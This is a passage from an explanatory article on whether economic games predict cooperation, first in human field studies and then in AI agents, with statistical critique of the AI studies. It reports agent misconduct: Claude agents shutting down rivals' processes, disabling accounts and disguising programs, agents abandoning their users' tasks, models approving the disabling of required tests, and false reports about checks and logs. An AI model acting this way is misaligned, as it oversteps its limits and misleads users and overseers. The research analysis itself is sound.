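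Averaging also has a limit when the goal is to predict a single act. In the example with a true correlation of 0.5, repeating the game until its reliability is perfect raises the observed correlation only from 0.14 to $0.5 \times \sqrt{0.16} = 0.20$, because repeating the game does not reduce the noise in the act itself.

### Building the setting into the game

Another remedy is to make the game more like the situation it is meant to predict. Wang and Navarro-Martinez tried this in another paper, *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (2023). Students first played versions of the dictator game. On a later day, they collected €15 in notes and small coins for taking part and walked out through a campus square, where a woman with a collection bucket asked them to donate to a charity. A few weeks later, they received an email offering information about volunteering.

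Across three experiments, the researchers gave the game a recipient in real need, then had players earn the money they divided, and then had them decide face to face. As the game came to resemble the request, its correlation with donations in the square rose sharply, but its correlation with interest in volunteering did not. The added realism helped the game predict one kind of generosity but did not make it a better measure of generosity in general.

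Two studies of small communities give opposite impressions of how well economic games predict everyday cooperation. In *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* (2016), Smith, Dyble and colleagues studied the Agta, hunter-gatherers in the Philippines whose camps differ greatly in how often people move in and out. They designed a food-sharing game in which each player saw photographs of up to ten camp-mates and received one token for each, worth a small cup of rice. The player could keep the tokens or give them to named camp-mates. In a second game, the rice started on the camp-mates' photographs and the player could take it.

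On average, people kept 63 per cent of the rice in the first game, but camp averages ranged from 27 to 100 per cent. People in stable camps gave more and took less. Every evening, the researchers also asked households in six camps who had given food to whom. In three of the camps, households clearly returned each other's gifts, and these camps were more stable on average than the other three (0.57 against 0.28, on a scale where 1 means no change in membership). So in both the game and daily life, people who expected to stay together shared more reciprocally.

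The study covered only six camps, and the reciprocal ones were also about twice as large as the others. Game behavior and food sharing matched across groups of camps, which doesn't show that a person who gave away more rice tokens also shared more food. The match is evidence about the direction of the relationship. Camp stability plays much the same role here as repetition does in the games that AI models play.

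Gehrig, Schlüter and Hammerstein (2019), in *Sociocultural heterogeneity in a common pool resource dilemma*, found what looks like the reverse in Zanzibar. They recruited 108 fishers from two neighbouring villages, Chwaka and Marumbi, for a game about a shared fishing ground. In each round, players in groups of four chose a fishing effort from 1 to 8. More effort earned the player more but reduced the return the group shared, so lower effort meant more cooperation.

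Chwaka's fishers use modern, commercial methods that researchers consider less sustainable than Marumbi's traditional gear, yet they cooperated more in the game. When groups came from a single village, Chwaka's fishers chose an effort level about 1.6 steps lower than Marumbi's, after adjustment for age, income and other factors. The gap appeared to widen when groups mixed the two villages, but the evidence for that increase is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. Using the game to judge which village looked after its fish better would therefore have given the wrong answer.

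As an explanation, Gehrig and colleagues suggest that Chwaka's fishers may have more practice in cooperating with people outside the family, which the game required. Chwaka has a large fish market, and its net fishers often work in crews of up to 20 unrelated people, while Marumbi's fishers work in family groups of two or three. The Chwaka fishers' nets damage the bay for reasons that have more to do with equipment and markets than with how cooperative they are. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the study covered only two villages and recruitment was not fully random.

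A realistic description isn't enough to make a game predict cooperation outside the laboratory. In Zanzibar, fishers played a game about fishing, but it left out the nets, the traders and the village's rules. The Agta game reproduced the actual decision, including the people it affected.

*Preferences and constraints* (Pisor, Gervais and colleagues, 2020) argues that a game that departs from daily life can still show what people would do without the constraints of daily life. In a Fijian village, one of the researchers had people give coins to neighbours shown in photographs, take coins from them, or pay to reduce what they received. The players gave reasons, such as helping the weak, that matched what the researcher had observed in the village. But because their choices were confidential, they punished each other more than observation of village life would have suggested. The game revealed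 a wish to punish that people normally hold back, so it helps researchers understand them but would overpredict how often they punish in daily life.

### What carries over to AI models

The figure of 0.14 can't be applied to models, because it describes differences between people, and nobody knows whether differences between models are more or less consistent across settings. Some of the obstacles have close counterparts in models, which react to the wording of a prompt and may react to signs that they are being tested. Selection is mostly not a problem, because a researcher can test a model without waiting for it to volunteer. Stakes are hard to compare, because a model can't spend the points it earns in a game.

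Noise lowers observed correlations for AI models in the same way, but researchers can measure a model's play very precisely by running a stored copy thousands of times from the same starting point with varied wording. As the limit of 0.20 in the example shows, they also need many observations of the model at work, such as a purchasing agent's conduct over hundreds of orders. If both measures reached a reliability of 0.9, the observed correlation would be nine-tenths of the true one. A correlation of 0.14 would then count against the benchmark, because noise could no longer explain why it was so low.

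The disadvantage is that there are few distinct models. Human studies can recruit hundreds of people, each of whom adds a point to the correlation. Ten thousand runs of GPT-5.4 give only one point, though a very precise one. Models from the same developer may also be too alike to count as fully separate points.

The shortage of models matters less when testing only whether a change affects cooperation in the same direction in games and in real use. A company could show its AI purchasing agent the supplier's past record for a random selection of orders, and compare the effect with that of showing a partner's record in a game. This would be close to a natural field experiment if the agent's instructions didn't mention a study. The suppliers wouldn't know about the study either, and unlike the model, they could lose real money.

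## Do game scores predict how teams of AI agents perform?

In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) measured how 41 open-weight models played six economic games. They then had teams of agents, all running on the same model, analyse data and write scientific reports. They conclude that game play predicts the quality of the reports, even after allowing for general ability. This appears to be the only published study that compares models' game scores with their results in a separate kind of work. Game play does seem to help predict report quality, but in many cases the more cooperative models wrote worse reports.

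### The six games

The standard version of each game has ten players in two groups of five.

| Game | How it works | Best for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest-Link | Each player picks an effort from 0 to 10 and earns twice the lowest effort anyone picked, minus their own | All pick 10 |
| Common pool | Each player takes 0 to 10 tokens from a pool of 100; what remains triples, and all players share it equally | Nobody takes any |
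| Common pool with sanctions | The same, but players can then pay 1 token to make another player lose 2 | Nobody takes any |
| Collective risk | Players receive 10 tokens in each of ten rounds; if they give less than 100 in total, there is a 50 per cent chance that all lose their savings | They give exactly 100 |
| O-Ring | Each worker draws 0 to 10 units from a shared pool to do part of a job, at a cost of 1 per unit; each earns 20 if both teams produce enough | All draw 6 |
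| Public goods | Each player divides 10 tokens between keeping them, a group pool that doubles and a wider pool that grows by half | All goes to the group pools |

The O-Ring game takes its name from the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. A team's output depends on its members' inputs multiplied together, so one idle worker reduces it to zero. Drawing units also depletes the pool of 200 that both teams need. If all ten workers draw $w$ units, each team produces

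$$1000\left(1-\frac{w}{20}\right)\left(\frac{w}{10}\right)^5,$$

and the job succeeds only if both teams produce at least 50. Five units each yield about 23, so the job fails. Six yield about 54, and every worker ends with 20 − 6 = 14. Ten yield 500, far more than necessary, and every worker ends with 10. Drawing too little ruins the job, while drawing too much only wastes units.

Several small models chose numbers near the top of the scale whatever the game. Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 1B chose an effort of at least 9.9 in Weakest-Link and took at least 9.5 tokens from the common pool. In the collective-risk game they gave 8.7 to 9.8 tokens a round, although one token from each player would have been enough. A habit of answering with high numbers would make a model look very cooperative in Weakest-Link, very selfish in the common-pool game and wasteful in the collective-risk game. Larger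 models such as Llama 3.3 70B adjusted more to the rules.

More capable models can have fixed habits too. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, gave five commercial models a collective-risk game in which six players start with 40 units each and need to raise 120 together. If they fail, they lose their remaining units with probability $p$. If everyone gives an equal share, each player keeps 20 units. If no one gives, each keeps 40(1 − $p$) on average, so giving is better for the group only when $p$ is above one half. Four of the models gave roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk, and four of the five gave even when the risk was zero and giving couldn't benefit anyone. When asked separately, several models correctly named the better strategy at each level of risk, but this hardly changed how much they gave.

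A high contribution in such a game may therefore reflect only the amount a model gives by default, not how it responds to a partner. That default could still help predict how the model performs in real work if it behaves the same way there.

### From games to reports

In the second part of Kumar and colleagues' experiment, four teams worked in sequence on data analysis, modelling, evaluation and writing. Each team had two or three agents, which could run code and pass documents to the next team. The four projects included one on changes in animal populations and one on detecting faults from industrial sensors. The teams shared one budget of between $0.50 and $10, which paid for the text they read and wrote. The researchers completed 17,388 runs, covering 3,473 combinations of model, project, budget and other settings.

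GPT-5.4 Mini graded the reports for accuracy (finding the main patterns known to be in the data), quality (sound methods with specific results) and completeness (having all seven standard sections). A second AI judge's scores correlated with GPT-5.4 Mini's at 0.88 for quality and 0.83 for completeness, but only 0.59 for accuracy. Two human experts also agreed less with each other on accuracy than on the other two measures.

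The statistical model has two levels. The first allows for noise in the game scores:

$$\bar y_{ig} \sim \mathcal N(\theta_{ig},\ SE_{ig}^2).$$

Here $\bar y_{ig}$ is model $i$'s average choice in game $g$, $\theta_{ig}$ is its true tendency and $SE_{ig}$ is the standard error, estimated from repeated runs. Noise makes a real link look weaker, a problem familiar from human studies. The method reduces this problem by pulling noisy averages towards the average for all models.

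The second level predicts the grade $y_{ik}$ of model $i$ under condition $k$:

$$y_{ik} \sim \mathcal N(\alpha + \beta^{\top}\theta_i + \gamma^{\top}x_k + \delta^{\top}b_i,\ \tau^2).$$

The vector $x_k$ describes the condition, such as the project and budget. The vector $b_i$ contains the controls for general ability: the model's size, whether it is a reasoning version, and its scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge and mathematics. The remaining variation is treated as random, with size $\tau$. Each coefficient in $\beta$ is the change in the grade, on a scale from 0 to 1, when a model scores one standard deviation higher in a game and everything else stays the same. In the table below, italics mark the one coefficient whose 95 per cent interval includes zero.

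| Game | Meaning of a higher score | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-Link | More effort | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Common pool | More taken | −0.065 | +0.651 | *+0.043* |
| Common pool with sanctions | More taken | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Collective risk | More given | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| O-Ring | More units drawn | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Public goods | More given | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

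In four of these games, the cooperative choice is clear. Models cooperate by putting more effort into Weakest-Link, taking less from either common pool or giving more to the public good. Of the 12 coefficients from these games, four link cooperation with better reports, seven link it with worse reports and one is unclear. For example, models that put more effort into Weakest-Link wrote reports that were more accurate but less complete and of lower quality. Models that gave more in the public goods game wrote less accurate and less complete reports.

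A company could still use such results to choose a model, because a score can help predict performance even if the relationship runs in an unexpected direction. But it couldn't just pick the most cooperative model. It would need all six scores and the fitted equation, and the best choice would depend on whether it cared most about accuracy, quality or completeness.

The O-Ring result is the most consistent, since drawing more units goes with worse reports on all three measures, but its meaning is less clear. Kumar and colleagues describe drawing less as conserving resources, yet their conclusion refers to models that "withdraw from joint processes", which would mean contributing less. In the game, a worker who withdraws no units does no work. The coefficient therefore links poor reports with waste if most models drew more than six units, but with doing one's share if most drew fewer. Scoring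 each model by its distance from six would avoid this ambiguity.

The largest coefficients are the hardest to take literally. The +0.651 for the common pool implies that a model one standard deviation above the average would differ in quality by 1.3 from a model one standard deviation below it, on a scale only 1 unit long. The two common-pool games involve nearly the same choice, so models' scores in them are probably very similar. The regression must then separate their effects using small differences, which often produces large coefficients with opposite signs. If a model takes one standard deviation more in both games, the two effects on quality mostly cancel, so its predicted quality rises by 0.13, while its predicted completeness rises by 0.35.

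The researchers also checked whether the grades had influenced the estimates of game behaviour, because their main analysis estimates both together. When they estimated game behaviour first, all the coefficients kept their signs, and they concluded that the grades had had little influence. However, the common-pool coefficient for quality fell from 0.651 to 0.418, and the share of variation in quality that the whole equation explained fell from 53 to 41 per cent. For accuracy, that share barely changed, from 30.1 to 29.6 per cent.

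### A prompt that changed the games but not the accuracy

The study also tests the claim about direction on a small scale. In some runs of both the games and the reports, the prompt asked the model to think about what others believe and intend (theory of mind). In the games, this moved play slightly closer to the best joint outcome. In the reports, accuracy changed by 0.002 and quality by −0.001, and both intervals included zero. Completeness rose by 0.023.

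This comparison is in one way more reliable than the game coefficients. The same models worked with and without the added prompt, so differences between models can't easily explain the result. The prompt also didn't significantly change how often teams passed documents to each other. The researchers suggest that models may be good at answering questions about other agents' beliefs but not use that ability in a long task.

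### Are there 3,473 observations or 41?

A model's game scores are the same in every report it helps write, so the game coefficients depend entirely on differences between the 41 models. But the equation for the reports has no error term for individual models, so it treats two reports by the same model as independent after accounting for the listed predictors.

If a model is bad at calling the tools it needs, all its reports will be poor for the same reason, but the equation counts each condition as separate evidence about the model's game behaviour. A standard remedy is to add a term $u_i$ for whatever else makes model $i$'s reports better or worse than predicted. Kumar and colleagues included a similar term for model families in their analysis of the games, but not in their analysis of the reports.

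Without it, the intervals for the game coefficients are too narrow unless the listed predictors capture every lasting difference between models. There are about 85 conditions per model. If a share $\rho$ of the unexplained variation belongs to the model, the intervals should be wider by a factor of roughly

$$\sqrt{1+(85-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho$ = 0.1, the intervals would be about 3.1 times as wide. The interval for Weakest-Link and accuracy, originally +0.008 to +0.030, would become about −0.015 to +0.053, and the intervals for quality and completeness would also include zero. All three O-Ring intervals would still exclude zero. With $\rho$ = 0.3, the intervals would be about 5.1 times as wide, and the O-Ring interval for accuracy would include zero, but those for quality and completeness would not. $\rho$ is unknown, but the researchers have published their data, so anyone could estimate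 it by refitting the equation.

Some models also account for far more conditions than others. One small Granite model accounts for 179 and Gemma 4 31B for 6. The five least-tested models, all relatively large, account for 51 in total, about as many as GPT-OSS 20B alone. The results therefore describe small open models better than large ones, and they include no commercial frontier models.

Kumar and colleagues call their result "predictive association, not causal identification" because a hidden ability could improve both game play and reports. Their controls make this less likely, but none of them measures how well a model uses tools or keeps track of a long project. These skills could easily affect a report that passes through four teams.

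### Good teamwork without a conflict of interest

Even if game scores predicted report grades perfectly, that would not show that they predict cooperation, because the agents all want the same report and no team gains by leaving the others short of money. A purchasing agent, however, could gain by breaking an informal agreement with a supplier.

The shared budget could have created a mild version of this conflict, since one team's spending leaves less for the next, but it seldom ran short. At the study's prices, 39 of the 41 models used less than 50 cents per run on average, and the smallest budget was 50 cents. The size of the budget had no clear effect on any of the three grades.

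The teams' conversations are the closest thing in the study to a direct measure of cooperation. Kumar and colleagues counted words and phrases from lists of 109 cooperative and 98 self-interested terms, which is a crude way to detect cooperation. Models that came closer to the best joint outcome in the games did not use significantly more or fewer of either kind of term. Cooperative terms appeared 22 times per 1,000 words and self-interested ones only 0.22 times, which is unsurprising because no agent had a reason to be selfish.

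A team's result can also depend on how its models work together, which a model's score from playing with copies of itself doesn't measure. In Huynh and colleagues' collective-risk game, groups made up of copies of one model could succeed if every player gave exactly an equal share. When the researchers combined two models in one group, a single player that stopped giving in the last round often made the whole group fail.

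One reason to use games anyway is speed. One run of all six games took a median of 1.5 minutes, against 10.4 minutes for one report. Game scores were stable after about 20 runs, which take about as long as three reports. A company with one specific project might learn more by running that project three times, but game scores would save time if they predicted results across many kinds of work. The four projects in the study are too similar to show whether the scores do.

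### How many models does a test need?

With one game score and one measure of work for each of $n$ models, the smallest correlation that is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level is

$$r_{\min}=\frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2+n-2}},$$

where $t$ is the critical value of Student's t distribution, about 2.02 for 41 models. A true correlation of exactly this size would still be missed about half the time, because chance makes the observed correlation higher in some studies and lower in others. The last column shows how strong the true correlation must be for a study to detect it 80 per cent of the time.

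| Models | Example | Smallest significant correlation | True correlation detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | CoopEval | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 25 | Affonso's battery | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 41 | Kumar and colleagues | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 100 | None | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 400 | None | 0.10 | 0.14 |

A researcher who gave CoopEval's six models a purchasing job could therefore detect only an extremely strong link between their game scores and their performance on the job. In people, the average correlation between behaviour in games and in the field is 0.14, and detecting a correlation that small would take about 400 models.

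Kumar and colleagues' test is also harder to pass than the table suggests. Their equation includes 11 characteristics of each model, six from games and five from the controls. With the other ten held constant, a characteristic needs a correlation of about 0.36 with the outcome to be significant. Their models also come from only 12 families, and some are the same model with reasoning turned on or off. If each family counted as one observation, which is the extreme case, a simple correlation would have to reach 0.58 to be significant.

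A better test of prediction would fit the equation to all but one family, compare its forecasts with the omitted family's reports, and repeat this for each family. Running the same test without the game scores would show whether they make the forecasts more accurate than the ability tests alone do.

### Can models predict their own behaviour?

Asking a model what it will do is even easier than having it play a game. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 11 models' answers predict their behaviour on four tasks. None of the tasks was a social dilemma, but the study shows how a promising predictor can fail in a new conversation.

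The tasks measured risk-taking, sycophancy (going along with others' opinions), honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. The models first answered questions about their attitudes and intentions towards each specific behaviour, based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, a psychological framework. They also completed a Big Five questionnaire, which measures broad personality traits such as agreeableness. The researchers varied settings such as the system prompt and calculated the correlation between answers and behaviour separately for each model.

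Stated intentions correlated with sycophancy at 0.47 when the questions and the task were in the same conversation, but at −0.07 when they were in separate conversations. For honesty, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Across all tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still showed a clearly positive link when the conversations were separate. The Big Five traits predicted almost nothing in either case.

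The models' answers about sycophancy were fairly consistent from one conversation to the next, but their behaviour wasn't. Kocielnik and colleagues infer that the questions influenced the behaviour that followed. Similarly, if a company had a model play a trust game and then negotiate with a supplier in the same conversation, the game might appear to predict the negotiation only because playing it had changed how the model negotiated. Kumar and colleagues avoided this problem by running the games and the reports separately.

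The problem was different for implicit bias. Models behaved almost identically from one conversation to the next, but stronger stated intentions to avoid bias went with more stereotyped choices (a correlation of −0.66), so taking those statements at face value would have been misleading.

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) compared different models instead of different settings of one model, so it is closer to a test of whether scores can rank models. Scores on questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality had weak positive or negative correlations with behaviour in other tasks. For sexism and racism, the models that behaved worst tended to get the lowest scores, which are meant to indicate the least prejudice.

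These results don't show that games will fail in the same way, because games at least record choices. But a test of game scores also depends on which outcome the scores are compared with. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) points out that many studies check questionnaires against tasks that closely resemble questionnaires, or whose link to the trait is untested. Writing a scientific report is different from playing a game, but it isn't an established measure of cooperativeness.

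*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether predictions of a model's choices in an economic game stay accurate when the game is reworded. It compares predictions learned from other wordings with predictions learned from the new wording itself, and the difference shows how much accuracy is lost. Researchers could adapt this method by replacing the new wording with records of real work, which would measure how much accuracy is lost when predictions learned from games are applied to that work.

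### Testing teamwork directly

Researchers can also separate teamwork from ability through the design of the test instead of statistical controls. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, gave 19 models 240 tasks based on sources such as accident reports, clinical cases and negotiations. Each model first tried a task alone with all the facts, then in a team where one member followed a script, for example to withhold a fact or press for an unsafe shortcut. Only the tasks a model solved alone counted towards its teamwork score.

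General ability still predicted much of the overall score, so Kumar and colleagues had good reason to control for it. However, models with nearly the same ability differed by up to 11 points out of 100. The open-weight models averaged 31 points less than the leading commercial ones, which is another reason to doubt that results from small open models apply to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

The conflict scores show how hard it can be to say which behaviour is cooperative. In these tasks, a model had to negotiate the split worth most to both sides combined while a teammate demanded a different one and threatened to leave. The leading models asked about the teammate's needs in 99 per cent of runs but accepted the weaker split in 81 per cent. They fully passed only 14 per cent of these tests, though their deals were worth 95 per cent of the best joint total. Models that did better on the other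 kinds of teamwork tended to give in more often, so they would rank high on a score for agreeableness but low on one for holding out for the best joint deal.

Behaviour in a small team could also be a poor guide to behaviour in a larger one. Claude Opus 5.5 agreed to approve switching off a required software test in 22 per cent of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43 to 48 per cent when four or more backed the request. In another task, models had to check their teammates' logs for tampering. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 never gave a false all-clear with up to four teammates, but with sixteen they gave one in 74 per cent of runs, usually because they hadn't opened every log.

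Wu and colleagues leave open whether a model's score predicts how well a team of several different models will perform. They also haven't compared their scores with play in economic games. Running Affonso's games on the same 19 models would be fairly cheap, but with so few models, a correlation would have to reach 0.46 to be statistically significant.

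## How do AI agents cooperate in open-ended and deployed settings?

In Wu and colleagues' tests, the difficult teammate follows a script and the task has a known best answer. An agent in real use has to work out much more itself. A matrix game, whose payoffs fit in a small table, fixes four things in advance that are not fixed in deployment.

| | In a matrix game | For a purchasing agent at work |
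|---|---|---|
| Who the other parties are | The other players, and nobody else | Suppliers, rival buyers, colleagues, and outsiders who never join the conversation |
| What the payoffs are | The prompt states them | The agent has to guess what each side gains, and people may disagree about it |
| Whether there is a dilemma | The prompt sets out the options and their consequences | The agent has to notice that its choice affects someone else |
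| Whose instructions count | The prompt sets one goal, or none | Its employer, its users and other agents may all want different things |

Researchers have tested agents in increasingly open-ended settings, from dilemmas acted out in conversation to trades with real money. What counts as cooperation changes from one setting to the next. An agent that is willing to cooperate can also fail because it lacks the ability.

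### Dilemmas in conversation

The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, placed agents in stories where they talk before they act, instead of giving them payoff tables. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes its five settings. Merchants haggle over prices, friends choose a pub, workers decide whether to strike, and two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders. In the fifth, contestants on a reality show discuss their plans and then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

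The organisers decided in advance which strategies were cooperative, and an agent scored higher when more of its group played them together. In some scenarios, copies of the agent made up most of the group, while in others it joined agents that the organisers had written. The 25 teams' agents averaged 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline agent designed to act rationally. Scores were 10 to 20 points lower in scenarios that called for skills such as persuasion or negotiation.

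Every team used the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, and wrote only the code around it. The contest therefore compared that code, and it can't show whether a model's game score predicts how it handles these scenarios. Several participants also reported that their agents scored markedly higher on the practice scenarios than on the 14 the organisers had kept back. For those agents, the level of cooperation didn't carry over even from one set of conversational dilemmas to another.

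*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a resource such as a fishing ground. Each month, the agents decide how much to take and discuss it with each other. A run lasts up to 12 months but ends early if the resource collapses. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) defines cooperation as continuing to harvest without exhausting the resource. In 2024, even groups of agents using the best model survived in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Those models are now out of date, but researchers still use the simulation, for example in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

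A collapse in GovSim can result from miscalculation as well as selfishness. Suppose a lake starts full, with 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish left after each month's catch double, up to that limit. Five agents can take 10 tonnes each every month indefinitely. If they take 12 each, 40 tonnes remain and grow to 80, then 20 remain and grow to 40, and in the third month there aren't enough fish. An agent that takes 12 tonnes may not have worked this out. The reproduction study considers this explanation and adds a warning to the prompt that the resource will shrink if everyone takes more than the sustainable amount. In a prisoner's dilemma, the player doesn't need to do this calculation because the prompt states the payoffs.

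### Coding partners

When agents share a job, researchers can measure cooperation by whether the product works. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. It worked in its own copy of the code and couldn't see its partner's assignment or edits, but the two could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the changes, and a pair succeeded only if the merged code passed all the tests for both features.

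Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded in about 25 per cent of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four.

Messages took up to a fifth of the agents' steps. They reduced conflicts between edits but didn't significantly raise the success rate, because agents tended to agree on who would edit which lines but not on what the code should do. One pair divided the lines between them but still failed because they had never discussed which parameter values to use.

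Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures to find their causes. In 42 per cent, an agent acted as if its partner weren't doing what the partner had said it was doing. In 32 per cent, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and in 26 per cent, the agents communicated badly. An agent gained nothing by breaking a promise, since both agents failed if the merged code did, so the broken promises don't look like defection. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing.

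That failure can hardly occur in a matrix game, where choosing "cooperate" is the same as cooperating. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 69 per cent of the time in Affonso's games, which wouldn't lead anyone to expect a 25 per cent success rate in pairs.

Part of the drop in CooperBench could come from splitting the information, because the single agent saw both assignments. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, separated this from the effect of having a partner. They gave 32 models small mazes in three versions. A model worked alone with the full map, alone with two maps that each hid about half the squares, or with a copy of itself, each holding one of the incomplete maps. Partners had to agree on every move. If the shortest route from start to goal has $a$ steps and $b$ steps remain when the players stop, their score is

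$$\frac{a-b}{a},$$

so players who stop two steps short on an eight-step route score 0.75. About a third of the models did worse alone with two incomplete maps than with the full one, but virtually all did worse with a partner.

Two copies of Grok 3 failed because one gave coordinates as (row, column) and the other read them as (column, row). Neither copy noticed, because the start (1,1) and goal (5,5) are the same in either order. OpenAI's o3 did better partly because its first message defined its coordinates and asked for the missing squares. Neither partner could gain by misleading the other, so these failures reflect a lack of ability, which a high cooperation rate in games wouldn't rule out.

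Newer models and better organisation have reduced the problem. *Relic* (2026) reran 47 CooperBench tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. A single agent completed 26, the benchmark's standard pairs completed 13, and pairs using Relic, a system for organising agents as peers, completed 28. Both kinds of pair used the same model, so a score for the model alone can't explain why the Relic pairs completed more than twice as many tasks as the standard pairs.

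*CoCoBench* (2026) tested teams of AI agents on simulated physical tasks. Average success fell from 48.8 per cent with two agents to 43.1 per cent with four, but the success rates of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed fairly stable. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), the most capable coding agents worked well with unfamiliar partners in a cooking game and in Yokai, a cooperative card game. Their results were mixed in Hanabi, another cooperative card game, and weaker models did worse.

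A lack of conflict can also look like cooperation. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), teams of up to 80 Claude agents had 12 hours to build a computer game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files, but most of their changes were never merged into the shared program. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on the same files and merged most of their changes. A count of merged changes alone would have put Opus 4.8 close to Sonnet 5.

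### When helping costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) reports an experiment designed to separate unwillingness to cooperate from inability. Ten copies of one model worked for 20 rounds. Each held some of 100 pieces of information and always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces. Agents could ask each other for pieces they lacked. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept its own copy. Every agent had instructions in its prompt to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

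An agent here gained nothing by refusing to cooperate, unlike a player in a prisoner's dilemma. But o3 completed only 17 per cent as many tasks as a simple program that always asked, sent and submitted. The older, weaker o3-mini completed 50 per cent as many as the program, and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79 per cent.

The researchers then automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95 per cent, so it could ask for information and submit tasks. It reached only 15 per cent when software made the requests and o3 had to answer them. A small payment for each truthful answer improved the results of models that had shared too little, which also suggests that they had been able to share all along.

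The evidence for unwillingness is weaker for o3-mini than for o3. In the ordinary version, o3-mini answered 94.6 per cent of requests truthfully, while o3 answered only 60 per cent. When software made the requests, o3-mini's output fell from 50 to 17 per cent, even though automation should have removed one source of failure. But the software asked the listed holders for every missing piece in every round, so o3-mini may have received more requests than it could handle.

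Small lapses in sharing can do a lot of damage. If each of the four pieces arrives with a probability of 0.6, the chance that all four arrive is

$$0.6^4 \approx 0.13.$$

Agents could ask again or ask someone else, so output didn't have to fall that far. But a cooperation rate is an average, so four cooperative choices out of five score 80 per cent, even though they may achieve nothing in a task that needs all five.

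Four of the eight models also played Affonso's games, which allows a rough comparison.

| Model | Cooperation in Affonso's games (%) | Requests answered truthfully (%) | Output when software asks (% of maximum) | Ordinary output (% of maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5 | 77.0 | 30.1 | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.6 | 52.0 | 70.5 | 45.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5 | 65.9 | 86.4 | 30.5 |
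| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3 | 45.4 | 18.6 | 38.6 |

The rank correlation with the game scores is 0.8 for requests answered, 0.2 for output when software makes the requests, and −0.4 for ordinary output. Four models are far too few to draw conclusions from, and a correlation of at least 0.8 would arise by chance one time in six. The pattern still makes sense, because answering a request is the closest of the three measures to a cooperative move. Ordinary output also depends on competence. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, answered most requests but submitted only 11 per cent of the tasks for which it had all the information. A study that compared game scores only with output could therefore miss a real link between the scores and willingness to cooperate.

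### When instructions conflict

Agents that share a workspace may also have users who want incompatible things. Anthropic studied this in an experiment based on behaviour it had seen in deployment. Three copies of a Claude model each had to translate the same program into a different programming language on the same machine, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran this 120 times per model and classified how each conflict ended. The cooperative outcome was a truce, in which all three agents agreed to stand down or to settle the conflict another way.

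All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's processes, disabled accounts and disguised their own programs. Claude Mythos 5 still reached a truce in 98 per cent of runs, sometimes after first locking the others out. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict was either ended by force or left unresolved.

Yet Opus 4.6 had the highest cooperation rate of the 25 models in Affonso's games, and Sonnet 4.6 was less than a point behind. Affonso didn't test Mythos 5, so we can't tell from these results whether games would rank the Claude models correctly. But they do show that a model can score high in games and still be very uncooperative elsewhere. Reciprocity may explain this, because Opus 4.6 rarely cooperated after a defection in the games, where it could see from the prompt exactly when its partner had defected. If a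 model mistakes an innocent clash for a defection, the same habit could start a feud.

Agents can also reach a truce that their users didn't want. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up the task their own users had set. The agents cooperated with each other, but a user might reasonably say the losers disobeyed.

Agents may also fail to notice that they are in a dilemma. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a computer system that could run only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with automatic requests. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. The situation resembles a common-pool game, but no prompt described it as one.

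### Cooperation that harms outsiders

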